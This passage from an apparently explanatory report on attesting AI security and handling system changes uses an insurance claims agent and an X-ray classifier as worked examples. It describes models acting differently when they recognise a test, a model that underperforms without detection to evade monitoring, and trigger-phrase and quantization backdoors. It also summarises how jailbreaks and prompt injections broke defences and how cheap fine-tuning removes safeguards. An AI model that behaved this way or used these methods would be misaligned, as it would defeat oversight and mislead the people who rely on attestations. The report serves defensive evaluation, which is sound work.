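| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Also trains the model on attacks, to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a separate detector | above 90% |
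| PIGuard | Does the same with a different detector | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked harmless, so a stricter detector would also have blocked many honest messages. On a selected subset of cases, the automatic search succeeded in 69% and the human participants in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because it counts a case as broken if any of them broke it, but it still shows that automatic attacks alone would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

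These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on its own benchmark. They also gave their attackers ample computing power and did not measure the minimum needed. By their standard, a defence isn't robust if a day of computation on a GPU cluster can break it. That standard suits research, but an insurer also cares about how much an attack costs. Few fraudsters would spend €5,000 on computation for a single payment of at most €2,000, unless they could reuse the attack on later claims.

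Defenders can reply that nobody should use such a defence alone. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers, but combining several detectors did not stop their own attacks. In a live service, the defender can also monitor accounts. OpenAI, for example, restricts or bans accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, so an attacker who needs thousands of queries may lose access before succeeding. Monitoring helps less if the attacker can practise on a downloaded copy of the model.

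A better reply is to train the model against an attacker that keeps adapting while the model trains. According to Nasr and colleagues, only such training has produced meaningful robustness in image models, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In its internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, compared with 18 before. The improvement is large, but the test attacks came from the same GPT-Red programme as the training. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are more convincing in this respect, because half the prompts in the fixed sets came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training.

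### What it costs to defeat a safeguard

Another measure of a defence's strength is how long it takes to break. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. In tests using requests for help with biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new attack. AISI associates this roughly fortyfold increase in effort with extra layers of defence, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

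Still, AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The increase also applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) put the effort at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Capability correlated only very weakly with resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so a supplier should not assume that moving its agent to a more capable model will make it safer from fraud.

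Hours are also an unstable measure of attack effort, because experts differ in skill, AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, and automation can make a difficult attack cheap. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. At a hypothetical rate of €150 an hour, the seven-hour attack costs €1,050. If it worked on the claims agent, a single payment of €2,000 would cover that cost, so even the fortyfold increase in attack time wouldn't deter this fraudster.

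In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in longer agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error. OpenAI says the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks found in other outside campaigns. This is useful evidence that the repairs worked against known attacks, but it doesn't show what the same experts would find in another six hours. An attestation for the final version also cannot cite AISI's test as if AISI had cleared that version.

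FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, instead measures cost in dollars. In July 2026 it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, all based on publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost of finding one on either model above $14,200.

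The same test shows how much the results depend on the choice of attacks. On Grok 4.5, random assembly produced 63 universal jailbreaks (6% of attempts), while expert guidance produced 385 (77%). A supplier that tested only random combinations could honestly publish the lower figure. The $14,200 is a lower bound only for this method, and someone with a new technique might need much less.

### How to word the result

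Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust. The most it can do is try hard to break the defence and fail. The wording of an attestation should therefore be "no success within this budget by these testers" and not "secure". For the claims agent, again with invented figures, the result could read:

From 3 to 21 August 2026, four testers chosen and paid by the insurer attacked version 4.2. They knew the system prompt and the filter rules, and saw the agent's decisions but not its internal scores. They submitted 6,000 manipulated claims, worked 320 hours and spent €4,000 on an automated search. No attempt led to a wrongful payment. The testers did not try to poison the model's training data.

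The reader learns who searched, what they knew and how hard they tried. The insurer can compare the 320 hours with the time it expects a criminal to spend. The date matters because someone may publish a better attack in September, which would be a reason to retest.

The attestation for version 4.2 also claims that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. This percentage is ambiguous on its own, because nobody knows which attempts a future fraudster will make. To give it a definite meaning, the testers can search for the most promising attack, then stop changing it and apply it to 299 fresh claims. If it never succeeds, that attack's success rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The claims need to be fresh because an attack that came closest during a long search may have done so partly by luck. The supplier can attest to this figure together with the search budget, but it can't attest that no better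 attack exists.

The statement should also include successful attacks. Suppose three of the 6,000 claims had obtained money and the supplier had then improved the filter. An honest report would give the three successes, identify the new version, and state whether the testers only repeated the old attacks or searched for new ones. The sentence "All identified vulnerabilities have been fixed" omits these details.

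### Whether acceptance criteria can be objective

A pass mark is objective if two competent assessors who follow the same procedure would reach the same verdict. A fixed set of attacks makes this fairly easy. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards relies only on defences that other developers already use in production, so a supplier that fails has little basis for claiming that the standard is impossible to meet. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor and accepts that meeting it does not make a model secure.

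The objection to a fixed set of attacks is that it cannot contain every attack, and that suppliers will train their models to pass it. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. An assessor can keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly, but this makes results from different years harder to compare. A proof of robustness avoids the problem only where someone can define all the permitted changes to the input, as with a certified radius around an X-ray image.

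A criterion based on effort, such as "no success in 320 hours", can cover attacks that nobody has listed, but the verdict depends on the testers' skill. A supplier could make the test lenient by hiring four beginners. The assessor can reduce this risk by first giving the testers an older system with known weaknesses and rejecting any team that fails to find them. AISI's comparison of two systems is informative because AISI attacked both, so differences in the testers' skill are less likely to explain the result.

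The most defensible approach combines a public minimum set of tests, which every version must pass, with an open-ended search by qualified testers. Both parts can have fixed pass marks, which a supplier could record under the acceptance criteria in CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282. Whether a system meets these criteria could be checked objectively from the work done and its outcome, but deciding that 320 hours is enough would still require judgement about who might attack the insurer and how much it could lose.

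### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in use. The research organisation Apollo Research examined the written reasoning of a late version of GPT-5.5 and found at least moderate awareness of an alignment evaluation in 22.1% of samples, OpenAI reports, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. The news site Forkast gives a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, although the tests may not be comparable. Awareness does not always change behaviour. When AISI searched over 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests, it found no model that reasoned about deliberately underperforming, but a few models noticed the test and acted differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can underperform without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring. All these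 methods can miss awareness that a model does not write down. An attestation of behaviour therefore assumes that the model acts the same way when it does not suspect a test, and the attester should state that assumption and report any signs against it. To test the claims agent, testers can plant instructions in copies of real letters, submit them among ordinary claims through the normal interface, and compare runs with and without signs of awareness. If the agent resists the planted instructions only when it mentions a test, the insurer should not rely on the overall success rate.

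## Judging whether a change voids the attestation

Testers finished work on version 4.2 of the claims agent on 21 August 2026, and its attestation runs until 28 February 2027. The supplier will probably have to change something in those six months.

### Why a tested system has to change

Security patches are the most frequent reason for a change, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make them compulsory for many products. Manufacturers of products with digital elements will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay during a support period, normally at least five years. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The law excludes medical devices, so it doesn't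 apply to the X-ray classifier, and it may not apply to the claims agent if the supplier runs it purely as an online service. But if the supplier sells the agent as software for the insurer to install, the supplier will not be able to refuse a patch just to keep an attestation valid.

Other changes have causes unrelated to ordinary software bugs. A researcher may publish a new way to hide instructions in an invoice, so the filter needs another rule. Garages may change how they write, or a hospital may replace a scanner, until the incoming data no longer resemble the test data. The provider of a rented model may also withdraw the version that the supplier tested. If the provider gave 60 days' notice, the supplier would have that long to choose a replacement, adapt the prompt and repeat a test that took nearly three weeks the first time.

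### Asking which claim the change could make false

An attestation can lapse while most of its evidence is still good. The statement for version 4.2 ends when any item in the manifest changes, however slightly. The supplier then needs a new statement, and the question is how much of the old evidence can support it. An attestation can also remain in force after its evidence stops applying. For example, a new scanner leaves the manifest unchanged but produces images that the tests didn't cover.

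For each claim, the attester should find the evidence that supports it and ask whether the change could make the claim false. The agent's attestation makes two claims about its behaviour. The claim that an outsider succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts depends on tests of the model, prompt, filters and tools working together, so a change to any of them could make it false. The claim about the €2,000 limit depends on a review of the payment code and assumes that money can't leave by another route, so adding a second payment service could make it false, but changing the model couldn't.

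People can imagine a way for any change to cause any failure, so the attester should ask for a specific mechanism and then for evidence that rules it out. If the changed component can't exchange data with the part that supports the claim, the existing evidence still holds. If it can, and the engineers expect the effect to be small, they need to test that expectation. The number of changed lines or weights doesn't determine whether the attestation is still valid.

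### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act asks a similar question about high-risk systems. A change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

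*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the idea comes from EU product-safety law. The Commission's guide to product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

The word "affects" is wider than "worsens". CERRE calls the definition direction-neutral, because even a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class can qualify. On a literal reading, an unplanned retraining that raises the share of urgent X-rays found from 94% to 97% might qualify too, since it changes the vendor's declared accuracy. The Act's preamble is wider still, because under the European Commission's *Recital 128* a new assessment is appropriate after a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it. A cautious provider would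 test the system after any change that might affect compliance, and seek a new assessment if the tests showed an effect.

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider doesn't intend to sell the modified version and only the current user will keep it. According to the product-safety guide, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This supports reviewing the evidence claim by claim instead of starting again.

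The same paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 43* page gives in full, has an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The X-ray classifier can't use this exemption because its weights are frozen between releases, but it doesn't need it, because the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned. CERRE reaches the same conclusion about a hospital's risk-scoring system whose provider declared a recalibration in advance.

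The claims agent is probably not high-risk and has had no initial conformity assessment, so the definition has no starting point for it. The insurer and the supplier can instead use the attested version as the starting point and specify in their contract which changes require new evidence.

The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), but it does not appear to have done so by early October 2026. Its May 2026 drafts cover which systems are high-risk. Its 27 July guidance explains substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines the term with the same structure, so a provider can borrow the method. According to CERRE, an earlier draft of that guidance suggested asking, among other things, whether an update gives attackers new ways in and whether it changes how likely or how damaging a known risk is. These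 questions suit a security attestation, but they wouldn't reveal that a classifier has become less accurate for elderly patients.

### Who becomes the provider

If the vendor of the X-ray classifier makes a substantial modification, it remains the provider and has to carry out the new assessment. If the hospital makes one, for example by fine-tuning the classifier on its own images, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider, with all a provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An insurer would change the claims agent's purpose in this way if it used the agent to set life insurance prices, perhaps by editing only the prompt. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds an agent to sift job applications.

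The first provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the Digital Omnibus added that the first provider must, where relevant, supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can now be fined if it does not. The duty does not apply if the first provider clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception seems to be of little use to the classifier's vendor, because its system is already high-risk.

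CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to oblige the new provider to tell the old one about the modification. The vendor might therefore keep publishing test results that no longer apply to the hospital's copy. A contract should require each party to notify the other of changes.

A separate rule applies to general-purpose models. The Act does not say who is responsible for a fine-tuned one, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the Commission issued guidelines. Under these, whoever modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* expects few modifications to reach that level. Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the original training computation can remove a model's safeguards,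 so an attester shouldn't use the rule to judge behaviour, though it may be a sensible way to divide up paperwork.

### The reward for leaving an old system alone

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), which concerns systems already on the market. A high-risk system that is on sale before the high-risk rules apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. For the X-ray classifier, those rules apply from 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that if the vendor lawfully sells one copy before the deadline, it may continue to sell the same type and model afterwards without additional obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. Older guides may give the wrong deadline. For example, in June 2026 Slaughter and May still read the provisions as protecting only systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

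A vendor that installs its first classifier in July 2028 could therefore sell identical copies in 2032 without showing that they meet Article 15. If it redesigned the classifier in 2029 to resist a new attack, and the change counted as significant, it would have to meet all the requirements and undergo a conformity assessment. A competitor that launched in September 2028 would have had to comply from the first day. The rule gives the older vendor a financial reason to postpone the improvement or to describe it as minor.

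The strength of this incentive depends on what "significant" means. The Act's original preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. On that reading, a routine patch would not end the exemption. The comparison is awkward, though, because an exempt system may never have had an assessment under the Act in which its provider could have planned the change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

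Under the rule, a hospital can still require evidence on Article 15's properties in its contract. It can refuse to accept "exempt under Article 111" as an answer, because the exemption concerns the vendor's legal duties and doesn't show whether the classifier is secure.

### Cases that the definition leaves open

CERRE tests the definition on a retailer's system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it staff records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

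- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model.

Whether a change requires reassessment depends largely on what the provider anticipated in the initial assessment, so a provider that assesses a wider range of uses at the start has fewer reassessments later. A similar change of settings occurs if the hospital lowers the X-ray classifier's cut-off from 0.70 to 0.60. The weights stay the same, but more images move to the top of the queue, and an urgent one may wait longer behind false alarms. The manifest is clearer than the law here because it lists 0.70, so the results apply only to that value unless the vendor also tested others.

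Linked systems are harder to judge. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate a patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set how readily an alarm sounds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives risk estimates that differ from those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has altered it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The alarm system's attester can deal with this by recording the range and distribution of the incoming estimates as a limit in the manifest.

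The definition also fits agents badly. An agent with many tools may start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should, and CERRE considers the rule on changes of purpose ill-suited to this case. Nor is it clear whether a vendor that sends a tenth of its customers' inputs to a trial version is still doing research or has already deployed a modified system. In either case, an attestation of the old version doesn't cover patients whose X-rays go to the trial version.

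CERRE recommends that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications. Companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the members that gave support or input to the series, would benefit from that reading, although CERRE says the views are the author's alone. As a possible safeguard, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. It says the extra burden should count against this check, but the check can take an attester little work. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the share of urgent X-rays found by half a percentage point, and the vendor tolerates a loss of one point. If the vendor compares each update with the previous one, every update passes, while the share falls from 94% to 89%. If the vendor instead compares each update with the attested version, which requires no extra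 test, the third one fails.

### What small changes have done to safety behaviour

An attester shouldn't accept the small size of a change as evidence that the attestation still holds. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two language models that normally refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with most such requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no harmful intent also weakened the safeguards, though much less. Both models are now old, but later work found similar effects in newer ones.

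| Model | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples | Harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Fine-tuning on a general instruction set | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | Fine-tuning on 6,000 samples of insecure code | Misaligned answers to selected open questions | 0% | about 20% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | Fine-tuning on 6,000 samples of secure code | The same | 0% | about 0% |
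| GPT-OSS-20B (2026) | Training on one harmful prompt | Harmful requests fulfilled | 13% | 93% |

The two GPT-4o results come from *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues. After training on examples of writing insecure code without telling the user about the flaws, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or praised dictators in conversations unrelated to programming. It did not change in this way when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. The number of examples was the same each time, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, so a retest without that phrase would have missed the problem.

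For the 2026 result, researchers at Microsoft set out to remove a model's safeguards by repeatedly rewarding it for complying with a single request for a fake news story. The result therefore shows what an attacker with access to the weights can do, but not what a careless update is likely to do.

The evidence on compression is more mixed. Hong, Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models stored in 4 bits per weight largely kept the trustworthiness of the originals across eight areas, while 3 bits lowered it considerably. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues, also in 2024, found that compression can undo "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove selected material from a model. With unlearning methods that also preserve general usefulness, models retained on average 21% of that material at full precision and 83% after conversion to 4 bits. These methods change each weight only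 slightly, so it often rounds to the same value as it would have without unlearning. An insurer that removed customers' addresses from a model in this way should repeat the extraction test after compression. Attackers can also exploit rounding. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but became malicious after conversion to GGUF, the format that Liu and Tsai examined.

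Changes to prompts and tools can alter a system's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its separators and capital letters, could shift Llama-2-13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Its developer, xAI, attributed them to an update, separate from the model, that had added instructions such as not being afraid to offend people. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that models which refused harmful requests in a chat often attempted them when they controlled a web browser. An agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 out of 100 harmful requests when people had reworded them.

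These studies show that neither the number of examples nor the number of edited words predicts the effect of an update, so the supplier has to measure it. They don't show that the claims agent will get worse after an update, since most measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, often with another model as the judge, and none measures wrongful insurance payments.

### Five changes to the two example systems

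**An operating-system patch.** The supplier installs a monthly patch on the claims agent's server. The operating system is not in the manifest, so the attestation continues. The attack tests and the review of the payment limit remain valid if the patch doesn't change the graphics drivers or numerical libraries. If it does, rounding may change, and the supplier should rerun a sample of recorded letters and compare the decisions. Either way, the supplier must recalculate the reference values for remote attestation, because the kernel has a new hash and the verifier would otherwise withhold the key. It should also revoke the old values. Refusing the patch would be riskier for the attestation than installing it, since the 1% claim depends on outsiders being unable to get into the computers. The "change of operating system" in Recital 128 more naturally refers to a move from one system to another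 than to a monthly patch.

**Lower precision.** The vendor converts the X-ray classifier from 16 bits per weight to 4 so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The domain definition, test plan, thresholds, labelled test images and evidence about the queue software all remain valid, but the test results don't. The vendor has to repeat the accuracy, noise and attack tests, obtain new proofs of local robustness, and put the new file's hash in the manifest. This costs less than the first round because radiologists have already labelled the images. The vendor should compare the two versions image by image, not just by their total number of flags. Testers can start the new search with attack images that the old version misclassified, but they also have to search beyond these because rounding the weights may have created new weaknesses.

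**A new hospital's scanners.** Another hospital buys the same classifier and connects a third model of X-ray machine. The manifest is unchanged, and the results for the first two machines are still valid, but they don't cover this hospital's machine. The local robustness proofs also still hold, but only for the images in the original test set. The vendor needs new evidence on accuracy and stability for the third machine. If the classifier is required to flag more than 90% of urgent images, a test on 167 urgent images supports this at 95% confidence as long as it misses no more than ten. Collecting those images is slow because, if 2% of X-rays are urgent, someone has to go through about 8,350 to find them. Legally, the case resembles that of the retailer that extends its system to all vacancies, and the answer depends on whether the intended purpose in the vendor's assessment was limited to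 the two tested machines.

**A new payment tool.** The supplier gives the claims agent a tool for instant bank transfers, which can divide one claim into several payments. The hashes and build records of the unchanged components remain valid. The review of the existing limit code remains valid only as evidence about that code, because the new tool might bypass it. A reviewer has to confirm that every transfer goes through the limit, then test amounts of €2,000.00 and €2,000.01, other currencies and divided payments. The new attestation should also state a limit per claim, because ten transfers of €1,999 for one claim would respect the old limit of €2,000 per payment and still cost the insurer €19,990. The attack tests need repeating too, since the model reads the tool's description and a fraudster may receive the money before anyone can stop the transfer. The tool alone would not make the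 agent high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft classification guidelines assess linked systems as a whole by their combined purpose, which here is still the payment of motor claims.

**An edited system prompt.** Customers complain about delays, and an engineer adds one sentence telling the agent to use its judgement when a document is incomplete. This changes the prompt's hash, so the attestation lapses. The evidence for the €2,000 limit still holds because the payment code is unchanged. The tests behind the 1% claim no longer support it, since a fraudster can now leave out the tax number in the hope that the agent will accept the claim anyway. The edit also makes the ordinary accuracy and run-to-run tests out of date. The supplier can begin by resubmitting the 6,000 manipulated claims from August. If any succeeded, that would show the edit had created a weakness, but if all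 of them failed, it would prove little, because the testers designed them against the old prompt. The testers need time to search for new attacks and then submit 299 fresh claims using the best one they find. Until they finish, the insurer can restore the old prompt or have a person sign every payment.

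## Approving and retesting changes planned in advance

The vendor of the X-ray classifier knows that it will retrain the model twice a year, so it can ask a regulator or a customer to approve a bounded set of future versions before they exist, rather than argue about the evidence from scratch at each release. The vendor writes a change plan that lists the permitted changes and the tests each new version must pass. The approval covers any version that makes only those changes and passes those tests.

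### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so later changes generally need a further submission. In 2019 the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan to address this, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a further submission.

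The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as FDA's guidance of December 2024:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, and states whether software or a person makes the change and whether every customer gets the same one.
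- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and their cumulative effect.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the X-ray classifier. The software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and extend it to more X-ray machines. The manufacturer would need a new submission to add detection of collapsed lungs, even if the new function were just as accurate, because the plan doesn't mention it.

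The manufacturer must also follow the planned method. In another example, a manufacturer's plan permits it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but it has to use a different reference standard (the method of deciding which answers are correct) from the one planned. That change needs a new submission too. Without this rule, a manufacturer could choose whichever reference standard gave the best score.

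The FDA approves the procedure before anyone knows the results. It doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, even when the manufacturer submits another version. The evidence for a planned update therefore comes from the manufacturer's own tests, much like a supplier's declaration made within limits a regulator has set. A hospital that wants more assurance can ask for the test report for each update.

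Regulators elsewhere are adopting the same structure. IMDRF (2026), the international forum of medical-device regulators, describes a plan with the same three elements. The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance is less specific. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not state how much detail the provider must give.

Most manufacturers have not used the option. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), more than half of them in radiology. If both counts were complete and used the same definitions, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had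 plans, so the two studies probably counted differently. Retraining also seems to have been rare. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) identified only six authorised devices that manufacturers had updated by retraining the model.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the existing plans are. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. A hospital should therefore ask for the performance thresholds before it buys.

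A change plan is harder to write for a system like the claims agent. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency notes that such devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails as well as their models. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the consultation's discussion paper suggests re-benchmarking modified devices, but that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. If the claims agent's supplier wants a language model to grade its retests, it should first compare the model's grades with human grades and state the required level of agreement in the plan.

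### A plan for the X-ray classifier

A short plan for the classifier might look like this, with invented figures and version 3.1 as the original attested version:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the same network on new frontal chest images of adults, at most twice a year. Add a model of X-ray machine whose resolution and brightness range lie within stated limits. |
| Data | Test on the 1,000 urgent images from the original test and 1,000 new ones from the past six months, plus 5,000 non-urgent images of each age. Use one image per patient, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Log everyone who adds or removes an image. |
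| Thresholds | Compare the share of urgent images found with version 3.1 and with the latest release. The 95% interval for the difference must stay above −2 points overall and −4 points for each machine. False alarms may rise by at most 1 point. A new machine passes with at most 10 misses in 167 urgent images. |
| Attack tests | Testers spend 80 hours searching for pixel changes that remove a flag. The changes they need must be at least as large as for version 3.1. |
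| Rollback | The hospital keeps the latest release installed beside the new one and can return to it within an hour. The vendor orders a return if monitoring shows a breach of a threshold. |
| Outside the plan | Images of children, side views, new kinds of finding, a different cut-off, compression to 4 bits, and learning at the hospital. |

The log of images helps against data poisoning. The FDA asks manufacturers what controls prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

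The test data are the main expense. At the 2% share of urgent X-rays assumed earlier, finding 1,000 new urgent images for each release requires going through about 50,000 X-rays. A smaller set would need a wider margin. With 250 urgent images, the interval could easily extend 2.7 points on each side, so a version exactly as good as the old one would fail the −2 threshold. The vendor could test less often by releasing one version a year, or share labelled images with other vendors.

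### Frozen models in aviation, patches in security certification

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a stricter approach to learning. Its proposed AI rules, published for comment in November 2025, cover only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, which excludes models that keep learning in flight. Developers can still retrain an approved model on the ground, but the new version counts as a change to the approved design. Under existing aircraft rules, a suitably authorised manufacturer can approve a minor change itself, but EASA generally has to approve a major one.

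Under the FDA's approach, the X-ray classifier would also be frozen between releases, and the plan forbids learning at the hospital. The main difference is that the FDA can approve a significant retraining before it happens, while EASA examines the finished version. EASA's approach protects better against effects that nobody foresaw when writing the plan, but it makes each improvement slower and more expensive.

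Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, has a procedure called assurance continuity. The developer describes every change to a certified product in an impact analysis report. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. After a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product but reuses earlier results where they still apply. Extending a certificate provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation, because nobody has tested the product against them. The developer needs a reassessment to cover those attacks, even if the product has not changed.

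EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, lets a laboratory evaluate the manufacturer's patch procedure along with the product. What the manufacturer may do afterwards depends on the patch:

| What the patch concerns | What happens |
|---|---|
| Functions outside the evaluated part of the product | The manufacturer reports the patch within five working days, and the certificate stays the same |
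| A minor change determined in advance | The manufacturer sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days, and the certification body acts on a new version of the certificate |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | The manufacturer can install the patch while the laboratory re-evaluates the product |

The rule on critical vulnerabilities would suit the claims agent. If someone publishes a working way to hide instructions in invoices, the insurer can't leave the old filter running for the three weeks a full test takes. The supplier could install the new filter at once, but the insurer should lower the payment limit or have people sign payments until the tests are complete. The attestation should describe the patched version as "under evaluation", because an emergency justifies installing the patch but isn't evidence that it works.

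### Retesting a new version

For a release under the plan, the vendor and the attester can follow these steps:

1. Freeze the candidate version, record its hash and identify which permitted change it uses.
2. Run the candidate, the latest release and version 3.1 on the old test images.
3. Run the same three versions on the new images.
4. Compare the results image by image, overall and for each machine.
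5. Repeat the attack search and any proofs that depend on the changed weights.
6. If every threshold is met, sign a new manifest and issue a new statement. Otherwise, keep the old version and record the failure.

The candidate has to pass on both sets of images. If it scores 4 points higher on the new images but 3 points lower on the old ones, it is rejected under the plan. If the losses all come from a machine that customers no longer use, the vendor can remove that machine from the domain of use, but should do so openly and before repeating the test.

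Now suppose that version 3.1 finds 940 of the 1,000 urgent images and the candidate finds 952. The candidate may find 30 images that version 3.1 missed but miss 18 that version 3.1 found. Accuracy on these images rises by 1.2 percentage points, but 18 patients whose X-rays version 3.1 flagged would wait longer.

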